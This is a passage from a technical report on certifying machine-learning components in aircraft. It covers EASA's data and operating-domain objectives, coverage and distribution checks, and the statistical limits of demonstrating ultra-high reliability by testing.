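The most consequential addition may be a credit for "net safety benefit". Conventional assessment covers the effects of a function's failure but gives no credit for the accidents it prevents. Under the draft, an AI system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its hazards would normally require. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set floor, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case. A traffic detector is a natural candidate because pilots who look for other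 aircraft by eye miss some of them. But the applicant would have to demonstrate the benefit before the system has much service history, and with less assurance evidence than its hazards would normally require. One source of data on the benefit in the draft is "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights to gather experience.

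## Evidence about the operating domain and the data

Nobody can write low-level requirements for a runway detector, so a description of its operating conditions and a set of labelled images partly replace them. A reviewer can check the description against the system's requirements, and the images against the description.

The link between the data and the trained network is looser than the link between a requirement and its code. A low-level requirement applies to every input of the kind it describes, whereas a labelled image specifies the correct output only for that image. Good data can show that developers trained and tested the network on a suitable sample of conditions, but not what the network learned from that sample.

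### One domain for the system, another for the detector

EASA asks for descriptions of two domains. The operational domain covers the whole system, in terms such as airspace, weather and time of day. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the machine-learning constituent, in enough detail for engineers to select and check data. Werner and colleagues point out that carmakers instead use "ODD" for the whole vehicle.

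For a runway detector, the two domains might look like this, with figures chosen only for illustration.

| Condition | System's operational domain | Detector's ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Daytime | Sun at least 5° above the horizon |
| Surface | Dry, wet or snow-covered | Dry or wet; snow excluded |
| Runway | Paved | Paved, 20 to 60 m wide |
| Position | On final approach | 500 m to 3 km from touchdown, on a path of 2.5° to 4° |
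| Sideways offset | Up to 3° | Up to 5° |
| Camera | Not specified | Blur of up to 2 pixels; brightness within set limits |

Under objective DA-03, applicants trace the detector's parameters to the system's parameters where they correspond. Some of the detector's parameters, such as blur, have no counterpart because they describe the sensor. EASA allows the component's ranges to be narrower than the system's, so that developers can confine it to conditions where it performs well enough. In exceptional cases a component's range may be wider, as the sideways offset is here, because training on more extreme views can improve performance on ordinary ones.

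Parameters can also depend on each other. On this approach path, an aircraft is 131 to 210 metres up at 3 km from touchdown, but only 22 to 35 metres up at 500 metres. If the developers listed height and distance as separate ranges, the domain would include an aircraft 200 metres up and 500 metres from touchdown, which is far above the path. EASA therefore expects applicants to record such dependencies.

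Excluding a condition from the operating domain makes the detector easier to build but adds work for the rest of the system. In the method Werner and colleagues propose, operators must not use a system in an excluded condition, or must switch it off. In this example, snow is excluded but the aircraft may still land on a snow-covered runway, so the pilot or a run-time monitor has to recognise the snow and stop relying on the detector.

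### What applicants must show about the data

Objective DA-04 calls for written data quality requirements. They cover matters such as file formats and protection against corruption, as well as the properties below.

| Property | Meaning | How a runway data set could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The data cover the whole ODD in the necessary detail | No images show a wet runway at short range |
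| Representativeness | The data follow the proportions expected in the ODD, and developers sampled them independently | Half the images come from one sunny airport |
| Accuracy | Recorded values are close enough to the truth | The distance log is 200 m out |
| Label correctness | The marked answers are right | An annotator marked a taxiway as the runway |
| Independence | The test set has no data point in common with the training and validation sets | A copy of a training image is in the test set |

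Completeness and representativeness can conflict. A dataset that matches real flying contains very few images of rare conditions, and adding enough images to cover those conditions well makes them more common in the data than they are in flight.

Wrong labels limit how accurately a test can measure a detector's performance. If 2% of the test images have the wrong label, a perfect detector will score only about 98%. A worse detector could score higher if it had learned the annotators' mistakes from the training images.

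The independence rule does not stop developers from using nearly identical data for training and testing. A camera that takes ten images a second records 600 during a one-minute approach, and neighbouring images barely differ. If developers put alternate images in the training and test sets, the sets would share no data points, but the test would measure little more than how well the model has memorised its training images. Developers can avoid this by keeping all images from an approach, or from an airport, in the same set. EASA expects strict independence for more critical components and may accept some shared data for less critical ones.

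Applicants collect data to match the ODD (DM-01), check the labels (DM-02) and divide the data into three sets (DM-06). DM-07 requires them to verify the data throughout. EASA lists errors to look for, such as using a different camera in development than in service, relying on a single source, and removing genuine data points mistaken for outliers.

In DM-08, the last step of the process, applicants reassess the ODD after the network has passed its tests on the flight computer. They also confirm that the test set covers all of the ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but EASA does not specify what level is necessary.

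### Too many combinations to cover

One way to measure completeness, which EASA gives as an example, is to divide each parameter's range into bands and count the data points in every combination of bands, or cell. With ten parameters and five bands each, there are

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells.

If an annotator took 30 seconds per image, labelling one image per cell would take about 81,000 hours, or nearly 50 working years. An eleventh parameter would multiply the work by five. One image would also be weak evidence of how well a detector performs in that cell, since a detector that fails half the time there has an even chance of passing.

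Applicants can test far fewer images if they cover every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. Ten parameters with five bands each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of bands, for a total of 1,125. One image covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all. EASA's objective LM-16 calls for an evaluation of the trained model that covers all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain (ODD). This check can miss failures that need three conditions at once, such as a low sun, a wet surface and a long distance, because 40 images can cover at most 4,800 of the 15,000 three-way combinations.

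Another approach is to sample conditions as often as they occur in service. The test score then estimates how often the detector will work in real flying, but rare combinations are almost absent from the test set. If 5% of approaches have a low sun, 10% a wet runway and 4% haze, and these are independent, all three coincide in 0.02% of approaches. A set of 100,000 images would contain about 20 examples. A detector that fails on 5% of images with all three conditions would still get all 20 right more than a third of the time.

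Developers can collect more images of the rare conditions, but this distorts the overall test score. Suppose a detector finds the runway in 99% of ordinary images and 80% of images with a low sun. If 5% of approaches in service have a low sun, the detector succeeds about 98% of the time. If half the test images have a low sun, it scores only 89.5%. Developers can correct for this by weighting the results, provided they know how common each condition is in service.

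Simulation can supply data for parts of the operating domain that would be expensive or dangerous to reach in flight, but the simulated images may not contain everything a real camera would record.

### Counting cells for a collision-avoidance network

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried to cover every relevant cell for a small system. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, used VerticalCAS, an experimental neural-network system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. The researchers' choice of bands gave

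100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells.

They then reduced two inputs to a single band each, because the other aircraft flew level in their scenarios and the previous advice does not describe the geometry of the encounter. This left 192,000 cells.

Next they removed encounters in which the aircraft could not come dangerously close in the time left. Their limit for a near-collision was 100 feet of vertical separation, and the avoiding aircraft could climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With τ seconds left, the altitude difference mattered only up to

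100 + (3,200/60)τ feet,

or about 633 feet at ten seconds. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, and 76,416 cells remained.

Earlier work had produced 1.97 million rows of simulation data, which filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%) and 2,001 of the final 76,416 (2.62%). These low figures show that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its completeness. They are not evidence against VerticalCAS, because the earlier simulations were not designed for coverage. The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

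The reduction may not be as conservative as Stefani and colleagues describe it. They say it discards no combination relevant to safety, which is doubtful for aircraft that were moving apart, because a faulty network could tell a descending pilot to climb back towards the other aircraft. Most of the reduction came from fixing two inputs, so the final count excludes encounters with a climbing or descending intruder. The researchers stress that a filled cell shows only that somebody ran a test there, not that the network behaved correctly, a limitation that code coverage shares.

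### Checking the proportions

A data set can fill most of its cells and still contain the wrong mix. For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, EASA suggests standard statistical tests. One is the chi-squared test, which compares the number of data points in each band with the number expected:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

A chi-squared test checks for any difference between the data and the expected distribution, so a large enough dataset will almost always fail, even if the difference is small. Suppose developers expect half their images to come from mornings, and 50.5% do. With 1,000 images, χ² is 0.1, well below the usual limit of 3.84, and the data pass. With a million images and the same mix, χ² is 100 and the data fail.

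Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, ran into this problem with their simulation data. Every parameter failed the test, including the time until the aircraft were closest, which was almost perfectly uniform. They turned to measures of how large the difference is. One of these, Cramér's V, is √(χ²/n) for n data points, which gives 0.01 for both sets of morning images. Another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

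D = Σ P log(P/Q),

where P is the expected share of the data in each band and Q is the observed share. It is zero for a perfect match and rises steeply when a band that should be well filled is almost empty.

The altitude-difference data spanned 93% of the range and filled 90% of the bands, yet D was 1.04. The researchers counted a D of 0.5 or more as a failure, though EASA sets no limit. Most encounters were within 500 feet, while the expected distribution extended to 2,800 feet in each direction. With a check that only counted filled bands, the data for this parameter would have looked nearly complete.

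The same parameter, altitude, scored 0.17 on Cramér's V, which counted as "good", but the published values of V do not fit the printed formula. For time, a V of 0.0013 with at most 1.97 million rows implies a χ² of about 3. Chance alone produces about 99 with 100 bands, so the data should have passed easily. The mismatch would be explained if the calculation also divided χ² by the number of bands. In that case, the printed formula would give about 1.7 for altitude, which would then fail on both measures.

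Deciding what proportions to expect is harder. Stefani and colleagues recommend using real-world data if they exist, then reference simulations, then physical reasoning and finally expert judgement. Their own demonstration used expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They accept that the altitude data failed partly because the expected distribution was too broad for realistic encounters. A failed comparison can therefore result from errors in the data or in the experts' expectations, and passing shows only that the two agree.

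### When synthetic data count as evidence

EASA lets applicants add synthetic data where real data are missing, but is stricter about the test set. The test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. However, the test set for a surrogate model, a network trained to imitate a trusted but slower or larger model, may consist entirely of data from the original model.

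The collision-avoidance networks are close to this exception. They compress the large lookup tables of ACAS X, an existing family of systems, to fit the limited memory of aircraft computers. Engineers can look up the correct advice for any input, so they can generate as many labelled examples as they like. This makes collision avoidance convenient for research on data, but a poor guide to how hard the work will be for camera-based systems.

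Developers can't look up the correct image of a runway in haze in a table, so they have to render one. Anything the renderer omits, such as dirt on the lens, will be missing from every rendered image. Developers can compare the runway detector's results on rendered and real images of the same approaches. Close scores support using rendered images for similar conditions. The support is weakest for conditions with no real images, which are usually the ones developers wanted to simulate.

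### What MLEAP found about measuring data

EASA commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical means of compliance for its hardest objectives. EASA hoped the results would eventually help ease some of the limits on machine learning in safety-critical applications. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the two-year project with EU funding. They studied the completeness and representativeness of data, and the generalisation and robustness of models.

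The researchers used three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. For the data work, they reviewed more than 80 references and identified over fifteen factors that affect how complete and representative a dataset is. They then selected promising methods and tested them on small practice datasets, then on larger familiar ones, and finally on the aviation data.

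One of these methods, principal component analysis, plots data with many values per example in two or three dimensions, using the directions in which the examples vary most. An empty area in the plot may mean that data are missing or that the combination never occurs. The plot does not show differences too small to affect the main directions. Another method uses entropy, a measure of complexity, to find areas where the examples are so varied that the set probably contains too few of them.

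The MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Final Report*, published in May 2024, calls the results encouraging, and the team dismissed few of the methods. But most of the tools were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness, and none could isolate even a few of the factors that influence them. The results were "fuzzy" and needed rigorous expert analysis. Methods that worked on tables and images did not necessarily suit other data, and the experiments on speech gave no helpful results. The team concluded that no single method was enough for any particular problem.

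This conclusion carries some weight because an Airbus company had good reason to want a simple test that an applicant could pass. Completeness remains a judgement that measurements can inform, and EASA treats it as one in its guidance. EASA expects applicants to assess each case separately, using several methods and a good deal of expert work.

### Deriving a component's domain

Both the measurements and the experts depend on the ODD, so its content matters. Werner and colleagues derived one for PyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that contains VerticalCAS and a similar set of networks for horizontal manoeuvres. They first described how pilots would use the system and set its operational domain: a class of controlled airspace between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, no adverse weather, and aircraft that broadcast their positions. They then divided the system into functions and assigned the networks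 the task of choosing advice.

For each network, they went through the system's parameters and decided which to keep, drop or convert. The vertical networks have no use for absolute altitude, only for the difference between the two aircraft. If each aircraft can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute, they can close a gap of

2 × 5,000 × 1 = 10,000 feet

in the 60 seconds that the domain covers, so the range became ±10,000 feet. The researchers looked for further parameters in the sensors, in an existing data set, and in a diagram of everything involved in an encounter. The diagram added the pilot's reaction time.

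The vertical domain has 16 parameters, and the table for the horizontal domain lists 18. MLEAP's domain for the comparable drone system has six. Werner and colleagues object that MLEAP's domain does not specify the type of aircraft, so data meant for aeroplanes could include helicopters. They also object that it omits how fast an aircraft can turn, which affects what advice is best.

They also criticise MLEAP for giving no distributions, although their own table leaves the distribution blank for every parameter that varies, to be filled in once data exist. A longer list of parameters also doesn't make the values realistic. For example, they follow earlier research in setting the pilot's reaction time to zero, but a pilot who takes five seconds to react loses about 830 feet if both aircraft are closing at full speed. Still, a reviewer can challenge "0 seconds" in a table more easily than a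 missing parameter.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Under the convention that Werner and colleagues adopt, developers assume that a parameter missing from the system's domain has no effect, and must validate that assumption later. The main objection to domain-based evidence is that a domain contains only the parameters somebody thought of. Suppose nobody considered large solar farms beside runways. The images could fill every cell and match every expected distribution without including a solar farm, and the detector might then misidentify one as a runway. EASA partly concedes this, noting that it is impossible to codify every background in an image.

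Objective DA-07 requires expert review, in which specialists in both the aircraft system and the learned component check the operating domain's parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other. Werner and colleagues add checks against industry standards and data sets that the developers have not used. These checks help catch problems that other people have already noticed.

A random sample of real flights will usually include common conditions that nobody listed, but it is likely to miss rare ones. If 1% of approaches pass a solar farm, a random sample of 1,000 approaches will almost certainly include several that do. If only one approach in 10,000 does, the sample has about a 90% chance of including none.

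The trained network can also reveal missing parameters. The MLEAP consortium considers the network one of the two pillars of data assessment, alongside the ODD, because its errors show where the data need work. If engineers notice that the network missed several runways near solar farms, they can add nearby solar farms as a parameter and collect more images. This works only if the data already contain some of these cases. EASA also warns that changing the data after a test may invalidate the test set, so developers may need a new one.

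Other methods compare whole images instead of listed parameters. EASA describes a program that checks whether a data set resembles the intended inputs, and out-of-distribution detectors run a similar check in flight. These methods could flag a solar farm even if nobody had listed it, but only if it looked unusual by their measure of similarity, so that measure needs evidence too.

Developers could also make the domain much smaller. If they seek approval for twenty named runways, they can photograph each one in every season, and the images will include whatever stands beside it, whether or not anyone listed it. EASA's guidance on reusing models allows for such approvals, with a function approved for one airport needing further approval for another. The smaller domain makes the detector less useful, and somebody has to keep checking the runways for changes, because the images would not show,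 for example, a solar farm built after approval.

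## Statistical evidence: how much testing can show

A team can run the trained network on suitable test images and count the errors. This gives the error rate on those images, but an authority needs to know the error rate in service, on images that nobody has collected yet. Statistics can bound the difference between the two rates if the test images are an independent random sample of what the network will meet in service. These bounds are useful for a component that is allowed to fail once in a hundred uses, but the tests needed for one that is allowed to fail only once in a billion flight hours would take impractically long.

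### What objective LM-04 asks for

Objective LM-04 in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* tells applicants to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit, holding with a stated probability, on how far a model's error in use can exceed its measured error. EASA calls the difference the generalisation gap and writes the bound as

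P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and δ is the chance that the bound fails. This chance comes from the luck of the draw in collecting data. If many teams each drew their own data and calculated a 95% bound, at most about one in twenty would get a bound that was wrong. Under objective LM-14, the applicant later checks the proposed bound against the test set.

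### A bound from the test set

The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. It applies to the average of n independent quantities between 0 and 1. Here, each image scores 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so the average is the error rate. The inequality limits how often the measured rate will be far from the true one:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

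Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin of error is √(3.69 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a detector misses the runway in 2% of the test images, the team can state with 95% confidence that the detector's long-run miss rate is at most 3.4%.

The formula does not include the network's size, so a network with a billion weights gets the same margin as one with a hundred, provided the test images were not used to train or choose it. Adding images reduces the margin slowly, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take 1.8 million of them. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it has to hold even for a network that is wrong half the time. For an error rate near 2%, the ordinary binomial calculation gives a margin of about 0.3 points.

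Testing several candidates widens the margin. If a team scores 50 finished networks on the same 10,000 images and wants all 50 margins to hold at once, it must divide δ by 50, which raises the margin to 1.9 points. This correction works only if the team fixed all 50 networks before seeing any test results.

### Bounds from the complexity of the model

An older approach needs no test set, because it bounds how far the true error can exceed the error on the training images. Training picks a network for its low error on those images, so the bound has to cover every network that training could have picked, much as the last calculation covered 50.

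Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1971 how to do this for infinite families of models. They measured a family's complexity by what is now known as its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines on a page, for instance, can divide three well-placed points in every way but can never do so with four, so their VC dimension is three. For n training examples and a VC dimension of d, EASA gives the bound

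gap < √((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

With 10 million training images and a VC dimension d of 100, the gap is at most 1.1 percentage points. But a neural network's VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. If d is a million, which is modest for a network that processes images, the same 10 million images give a bound of 55 points. Reducing the bound to one point would take about 124 billion images. The bound is valid but nearly useless, because it must also hold for networks that have only memorised the training images.

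PAC-Bayes bounds can be tighter. Engineers choose a probability distribution over the weights before they see the training data, and the bound depends on how far training moves the network from it. One common form is

gap ≤ √((KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before training. With 10 million images, a KL of 1,000 gives a limit of 0.7 points, but a KL of a million gives 22. Training a large network to high accuracy tends to fix many weights at precise values far from where they started, which makes KL large. The bound also describes the average performance of networks drawn at random from the trained distribution, whereas an aircraft would carry one frozen network.

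EASA concluded from the first CoDANN report that generalization bounds for large models are often too loose unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It leaves open the possibility of tighter bounds and mentions compressing a network as a way to get them. Meanwhile, applicants can use bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on model complexity, if they can obtain a large test set in addition to their training data.

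### What MLEAP found

Researchers in EASA's *MLEAP* project tested several published bounds, first on miniature models and then on their aviation applications. The bounds could be precise enough for moderately sized networks to give confidence that performance on the test set would persist, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. They also behaved differently between network designs, so the team could not draw general conclusions from its results with any single method. Its review found that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network with a better score may do worse on new data.

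The MLEAP consortium therefore recommends other analyses alongside the bounds, such as simulation and conformal prediction (which gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate). It also wants developers to study where errors fall. Its aircraft-inspection application had a target of 95% accuracy, and the remaining 5% could be harmless or serious depending on their location. For example, a detector that misses one dent in twenty at random poses a different risk from one that misses every dent on the underside of the wing.

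The project also studied what EASA calls stability, which concerns ordinary disturbances such as sensor noise, and robustness, which concerns adverse conditions such as fog. Engineers can test both statistically by disturbing the images and measuring the change in performance. These tests may be the easiest to set up, but no sample can cover every possible input. Field trials and expert judgement are practical but give less confidence, and the consortium would consider relying on them only where little is at stake. Mathematical proofs give stronger results, but mostly only for inputs close to particular examples. The consortium advises combining the methods.

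### When a test finds no failures

A margin of one or two points is enough when the requirement is itself a few per cent. For rare failures, the best result a test can give is none at all. If a component fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

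(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For 10,000 images without an error it gives an upper limit of 0.03%.

To show that a landing system fails at most once in 100,000 landings, a team needs 300,000 landings without a failure. Twenty aircraft making ten landings a day each would take about four years to complete them. If one landing fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of landings, and the team needs 474,000 landings in total. To show at most one failure per billion flight hours, the team needs three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night 342 years.

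The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one per billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, there is about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The target traditionally excludes software faults, an exemption they consider unreasonable when engineers treat every other risk quantitatively.

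### The argument from 1993

Safety analysts give software no failure rate, but the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program whose faults never change still fails at unpredictable times, because its surroundings supply the inputs that trigger them. The same is true of a frozen network. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

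Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six recorded stages of repair. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

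Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that run rarely but can be tested quickly. A program that handles one input a day, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Developers of a runway detector can also replay images much faster than an aircraft collects them, but they are short of independent landing approaches with known right answers. They can generate as many as they like with a simulator, but the result then depends on how faithful the simulator is.

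Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an assessor who starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. An assessor can start with a more favourable belief, and in the simplest version of the model, that belief has the same effect as hours of testing already completed. An assessor who initially gives the system an even chance of surviving a million hours will, after 1,000 failure-free hours, give it an even chance of surviving another 1,001,000, so practically all of the final confidence was there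 before the test began.

### The 275 million miles

The same arithmetic produced a well-known figure for driverless cars. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. The rule of three gives

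3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles without a death, which was enough to show, at the same confidence level, only that its death rate was no more than about 210 times the human rate.

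A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, while a fleet ten times as safe would have about a 75% chance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths if the rate matched that of human drivers. Injuries are far more common, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars have since covered a distance comparable to the 275 million miles, but they did so in commercial service, not as a requirement for entering it.

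### Images are not independent trials

All these calculations assume independent trials, but video frames are far from independent. Suppose the 10,000 test images come from 100 approaches of 100 images each. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any quantity between 0 and 1, so the team can score each approach by its share of wrong images instead of scoring each image separately. This allows for any amount of similarity within an approach, but n falls from 10,000 to 100 and the margin grows from 1.4 points to 13.6. If the approaches lead to only ten runways, and the errors depend mainly on the runway, n is effectively 10 and the margin is 43 points.

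Real data will usually fall between these extremes, so it helps to measure how long errors last. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) measured this for a landing system that Daedalean studied with the FAA. They also flew eighteen approaches with the system over two flights and reported that it performed well. Even if all eighteen approaches had been flawless and independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 15%.

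### From an error rate per image to a failure rate per landing

Safety analysts need to know how often a landing goes wrong, not how often an image does. For a system that fails whenever it mishandles a single input, Butler and Finelli give the conversion

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt),

where p is the chance of failure per input, K the number of inputs per second and t the time in seconds. A one-minute approach at ten images a second has 600 images. If the detector misplaces the runway in one image out of a thousand, and one such error is enough to spoil the landing, 45% of landings will fail.

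No sensible designer would build the system that way. A conventional tracking program can smooth over isolated errors, so let the landing fail only if five images in a row are wrong. If errors are independent, the chance is about

600 × 0.001⁵ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹³,

far better than any aviation requirement. But now let the errors come in bursts of ten images, because glare on the lens lasts for a second. The detector still gets one image in a thousand wrong on average. That is 0.6 wrong images per approach, or 0.06 bursts, and each burst is long enough to defeat the tracker. About 6% of landings will fail.

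The two detectors have the same accuracy per image, but their failure rates per landing differ by a factor of around a hundred billion. Accuracy on a shuffled test set cannot distinguish them. The team has to test whole approaches, with the images in order, and the sample size for the rule of three is then the number of approaches, not images.

### New conditions and new weights

A clean test record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. If 1% of the images in service come from a condition missing from the test set, the network could get all of them wrong, raising its error rate by as much as one percentage point. A larger test set with the same gap would not reduce this figure, so every bound here depends on how representative the data are. Conventional software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment,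 and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

When a developer changes a network, the count of failure-free operation starts again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini argue that even in conventional software, a repair may introduce a new fault worse than the one it removed, and the only way to regain full confidence seems to be another long run without failure. A programmer can point to the lines a repair changed, but retraining can change every weight in a network, including those behind answers that used to be right. The team should rerun its old test images, which takes only an afternoon and will reveal many of the things that got worse. But if failures on those images guided the retraining, the images no longer count as a fresh sample. A developer who improves a network every year will never accumulate the operating record needed to demonstrate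 a very low failure rate.

### Starting from prior evidence

One reply to these numbers is that nobody approves a system on test results alone. The design, the development process and earlier products all give some reason to expect it to work. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of using such evidence without claiming too much for it. The assessor states one limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than some low value ε. The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. In this case, it puts the 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above the required limit b, where a bad system is hardest to catch. After n trials without failure, an assessor with initial confidence θ can have at least this much confidence that the system meets its requirement:

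θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn)).

Suppose the requirement is no more than one failure in 100,000 landings, and the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the system achieves one in a million. About 83,000 landings without a failure then raise confidence in the requirement to 95%, compared with 300,000 under the rule of three. If the initial confidence is only 50%, the number is 327,000, so the prior evidence does not reduce the testing needed. For a requirement of one failure per billion hours, even an assessor who starts with 90% confidence in a rate ten times lower needs about 830 million hours without a failure.

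It is also hard to justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all of its first n projects. For an assessor with no other information, the chance that the next project succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

If eight out of eight earlier systems succeeded, the probability that the next one will succeed is 90%. But success here means a failure rate below one in a million landings, and showing this by testing would take three million landings without a failure for each of the eight systems. This is a serious difficulty for learning assurance, which does not yet have such a record. Conventional software has a further advantage, because a simple program might contain no faults and its engineers can therefore assign some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, which is impossible for a camera-based network that has already made errors on its test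 set.

### Adding independent channels

Redundancy could offer a much bigger gain. If three programs vote and each fails on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion, provided their failures are independent. Engineers could then test each program to a feasible level and calculate the combined failure rate from the individual ones.

Butler and Finelli object that the independence itself needs proof. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. At lower failure rates, testing can't easily rule out the same problem. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence predicts a joint failure about once in three billion hours. The true rate could be once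 in ten million hours, and a century of testing would still probably show no joint failures.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two runway detectors each fail on a random half of images with heavy glare and on no others, and 1% of images have heavy glare. Each detector fails on 0.5% of images overall. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0025% of images, but both actually fail on 0.25%, a hundred times as often. A second channel is still worth having. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that separately developed versions bring some increase in reliability over a single one. Adding a radio receiver to a camera should work better than adding a second camera, because glare does not affect the receiver. The designers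 still have to measure how often both channels fail, and at very low rates that measurement runs into the same limit as before.

### Asking for less

The remaining option is to use learned components only where failures matter less. For large aircraft, the usual target for a major failure, associated with level C, is at most one per 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming this takes 300,000 hours without such a failure. A test programme with two or three aircraft could not fly that many hours before approval, but 100 airliners flying 3,000 hours each would do so in a year of service. EASA's initial exclusion of levels A and B therefore keeps learned components roughly where experience can still correct a mistaken approval. But the exclusion could also rule out EASA's own example of a landing-guidance system, which can contribute to hazardous failures that normally require level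 B. The usual target for those failures is at most one per ten million hours, which would take 30 million hours to confirm.

Engineers disagree about how much weight to give the cases where reliability can be measured. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing even at its strictest level while recognising, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He therefore expects standards to omit quantification, and warns that a developer who only follows the standard may miss an opportunity to reduce risk. The developer of a level C runway detector could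 take that opportunity by measuring failures per landing, even if no objective required it.

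## DARPA's Assured Autonomy program: evidence renewed during operation

Passing tests is evidence of safety only in conditions like those tested, and a vehicle in service will eventually encounter others. In August 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, briefed prospective contractors on a program meant to address this problem. The briefing, *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), set the goal of guaranteeing the safety of autonomous vehicles with learned components, even in adversarial environments.

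DARPA's public page for the program, *Assured Autonomy*, defines a learning-enabled component as one whose behaviour comes from "background knowledge" that it acquires and updates through a "learning process" while operating in a changing, unstructured environment. This definition covers components that keep learning in service, but the experiments described below all used networks trained beforehand. Under continual assurance, engineers judge provisionally at design time that a system is safe and functions correctly, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that judgement as the system and its surroundings change.

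### Evidence that holds under conditions

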